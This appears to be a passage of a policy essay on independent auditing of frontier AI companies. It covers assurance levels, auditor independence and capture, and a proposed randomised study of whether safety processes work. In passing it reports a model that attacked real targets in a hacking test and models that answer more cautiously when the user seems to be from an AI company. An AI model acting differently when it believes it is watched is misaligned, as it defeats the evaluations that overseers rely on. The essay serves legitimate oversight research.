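*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for producing harder evidence. Outside auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's conclusion.

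| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months with one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
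| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. But an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can't detect decoupling, the gap between a company's documents and its practice. The recommended minimum would therefore do little to resolve the main doubt about formal process. An outsider who wants to know whether a safety committee influences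 releases needs at least AAL-2.

Under the plan, auditors would also examine the whole company, because a correct verdict on one product can mislead people about the rest. Auditors who check the most visible system may miss a riskier one elsewhere, an error the plan calls "portfolio blindness". Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, even an excellent audit of ChatGPT could have missed both the unreleased research model and the weak test environment.

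To keep audits independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. Many of the plan's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, so readers have reason for some caution about the recommendations. There is less reason to be cautious about the list of what each level would miss, because it makes audits look less useful.

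### Checking the steps or checking the safety

A procedural audit checks whether the company followed its stated steps, while a substantive audit also checks whether the steps kept risk low. The annual outside review that Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy was procedural.

The four shortfalls Anthropic reported after checking its own compliance in 2024 suggest what such a review might find. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. All four would appear on a checklist as departures from the rules, but the three-day delay hardly matters for safety, while the missing techniques could matter a great deal. Anthropic judged that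 all four posed minimal risk, and a substantive auditor would have tested that judgement.

The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but it also means whoever next reviewed the company's procedures would have found better compliance with a looser rule.

Outside review under Anthropic's newer policy can go further, because it covers the Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks are justified. But Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 required such a review only for a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and only if Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request reviews at other times, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These changes make outside review more independent,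 provided the Trust uses its power.

The case for substantive audits gets stronger as frameworks become more flexible. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's 2024 revision, accepted that it is hard to specify every safeguard in advance. But it argued that looser rules make the checks on each decision more important, and that a more ambitious approach would include strong outside auditing. If a policy says only that the company will make a good argument for safety, an auditor would have to assess the argument itself, because confirming that one exists shows very little.

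### What outside reviews have found so far

No developer has yet had the kind of company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first at AAL-1. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

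METR came closer to a substantive audit in November 2026 when it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it used internal information to examine a judgement whose evidence Anthropic had partly redacted. AISI also made a substantive discovery, that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets, but it came from one hacking exercise rather than an inspection of the company.

An adverse finding makes a release safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence that companies act on such findings. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new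 safeguard, that it credited to the finding.

That is a demanding standard, and companies surely fix some problems without announcing it or saying who found them. Even if they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 43% of the significant findings would still lack an adequate response. The study also found that governments had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings and taken binding action in only one case. The 86% is best read as the share of significant findings for which outsiders can't tell whether a review changed anything. A developer could reduce it with little effort by publishing its answer to each serious finding, which a careless developer would find awkward to do honestly.

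Reviewers also depend on access that companies can withdraw. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month, and AISI had disclosed the Mythos 5 incident only weeks earlier. No public evidence links the disclosure to the refusals, but an evaluator that relies on companies' goodwill has to consider how a critical report might affect its access.

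### California's choices

California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. According to ARI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the "trust but verify" approach behind the law, warned that transparency alone isn't enough.

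The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, is a guide to carrying out that approach. It says that rules made too soon may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves society exposed, and it presents SB 53 as an answer because the law is supposed to produce the evidence that later rules will need. It leaves open questions such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

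Detail matters most for telling real process from paperwork, because outsiders can catch a developer breaking a rule only if the rule is specific, as in the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers that Forlini reported. Better incident reports would also help, but only if developers keep the evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify how to investigate them or what evidence to keep. If the logs have been deleted by the time an auditor arrives, the auditor can't use them to reconstruct what a model did.

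*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit. A registry makes auditors easier to find, but a definition of an adequate audit would do more to stop a company from calling a week of testing an audit.

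### Cost, leaks, capture and early standards

Cost is the weakest objection to audits for the largest companies. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of a developer's $50 billion revenue. The same audit could be a burden for a small developer, which is a reason to scale the requirement to risk. Finding qualified auditors is harder than paying for them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Audits also take up the developer's staff time, though Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard protocols and a dedicated liaison would reduce this.

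The fear of leaks is more justified. An evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas between them, and Charnock and colleagues note that even partial access to a model's internals can reveal parts of its design. Other industries manage similar risks with secure rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. But some of the remedies under discussion would weaken the audits. Reuters reports that one is to have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company can't observe, so that it can't prepare for the next test. A neutral security officer could watch for leaks without learning the tests.

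The most serious problem is probably capture, in which auditors come to serve the company they are meant to check. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside Anthropic with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo warned that auditors who socialise with staff will find it hard to criticise them. Money can compromise auditors too. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. A frontier AI auditor would have only about a dozen possible clients.

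This field is small, and people already move between AI companies and the groups that study or oversee them. Since their work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but they show why waiting periods matter. Critics also see a possible bias in the other direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a grave danger. Assigning auditors by lot from an approved list and paying them from a common fund would reduce both worries, because neither the company nor a sympathetic funder would choose the auditor.

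Setting standards too early is also a risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* argues for starting with required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives an example from biology. The company's models now pass most quick tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A law written around the quick tests would have become useless within a few years. This is a good argument against fixing particular tests in law, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to let outsiders choose the tests, because that requirement doesn't go out of date.

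### A study that could answer the question

Audits can check one company at a time. To learn whether formal process predicts or causes safer releases, researchers would need to record their predictions before each launch and then measure every developer's models the same way.

The study would start by having one team read the developer's framework before each release and give dated probabilities for what the company will do, such as an 80% chance that it will restrict access if its model passes a certain cyber threshold. A second team would forecast the same events from everything except the framework, including the company's past conduct and how close its competitors are. Researchers would score each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (the Brier score), where lower is better. If the company does restrict access, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 50%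 scores 0.25. Where a framework is too vague to support a forecast, the first team would have to guess like the second, so the company would get no credit for vague promises.

Independent testers would then retest every release, using tests the developer hasn't seen, and record whether they find a serious failure that the system card doesn't disclose. They would need to disguise the tests as ordinary use. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company.

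Comparing retests between developers can't settle the question, however many models they release. Suppose lasting differences between companies account for a third of the variation in results that process doesn't explain, roughly the share Wang, Han and colleagues found in one set of tests. Even an unlimited number of releases from twelve developers would then provide no more information than 12 ÷ ⅓, or 36, independent releases.

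The study therefore needs a lottery within each company, like the one that chose American workplaces for inspection. Before launch, auditors who can publish their findings would substantively inspect a random half of each developer's releases. The people who do the retests would not know which releases had been inspected. Developers could also randomise an internal step, such as having a second team try to draw out dangerous abilities.

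| If formal process... | Forecasts near thresholds | Retests across developers | Lottery within developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes releases safer | The framework improves them | Developers with stronger process fail less | Releases with the extra step fail less |
| only marks out careful companies | The framework improves them | Developers with stronger process fail less | No difference |
| is mostly paperwork | No improvement | No difference | No difference |

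The smaller the effect, the more releases the lottery must include. The figures below are for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. They assume 72 releases a year, six from each of twelve developers. Six a year is about half the rate per company in GovAI's count of past releases.

| Serious failures without and with the extra step | Releases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
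| 40% and 10% | About 64 | Under a year |
| 40% and 20% | About 164 | A little over two years |
| 30% and 20% | About 590 | About eight years |

The middle case is a reasonable target. If 164 releases showed no difference, with failures in 30% of both groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 percentage points better to 14 worse. That would rule out a fall in failures from 40% to 20%, but not a modest benefit. The study would probably underestimate the benefit a little, because a company that learns from one inspection will apply the lesson to releases that weren't inspected.

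The forecasts would take longer. If reading the framework improves the average score by 0.05, and the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.2 across forecasts, researchers need about 125 independent forecasts. Routine releases add little, because both teams will correctly predict that the company launches on time. If each release near a threshold provides the equivalent of two independent forecasts, the study needs about 63 of them. Collecting that many would take roughly five years if one release in six comes near a threshold.

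Incident rates could provide a separate check if the study counts near misses per hour of work by AI agents. The study should also stage some incidents to measure how many each developer detects, because raw counts make the companies that search hardest appear less safe. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 68 incidents. If one group had 10 near misses per million hours and the other had 5, the developers would reach that number after about 9 million hours of agent work between them. A similar study of severe incidents might take 150 years.

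The lottery and the count of near misses require the developers' cooperation, or a law that compels it. Few careless companies would agree to random inspection with published results, so volunteers would be an unrepresentative group, but volunteering would itself be some evidence of care. Researchers could begin the forecasts with the next release without anyone's permission, using frameworks that are already public.
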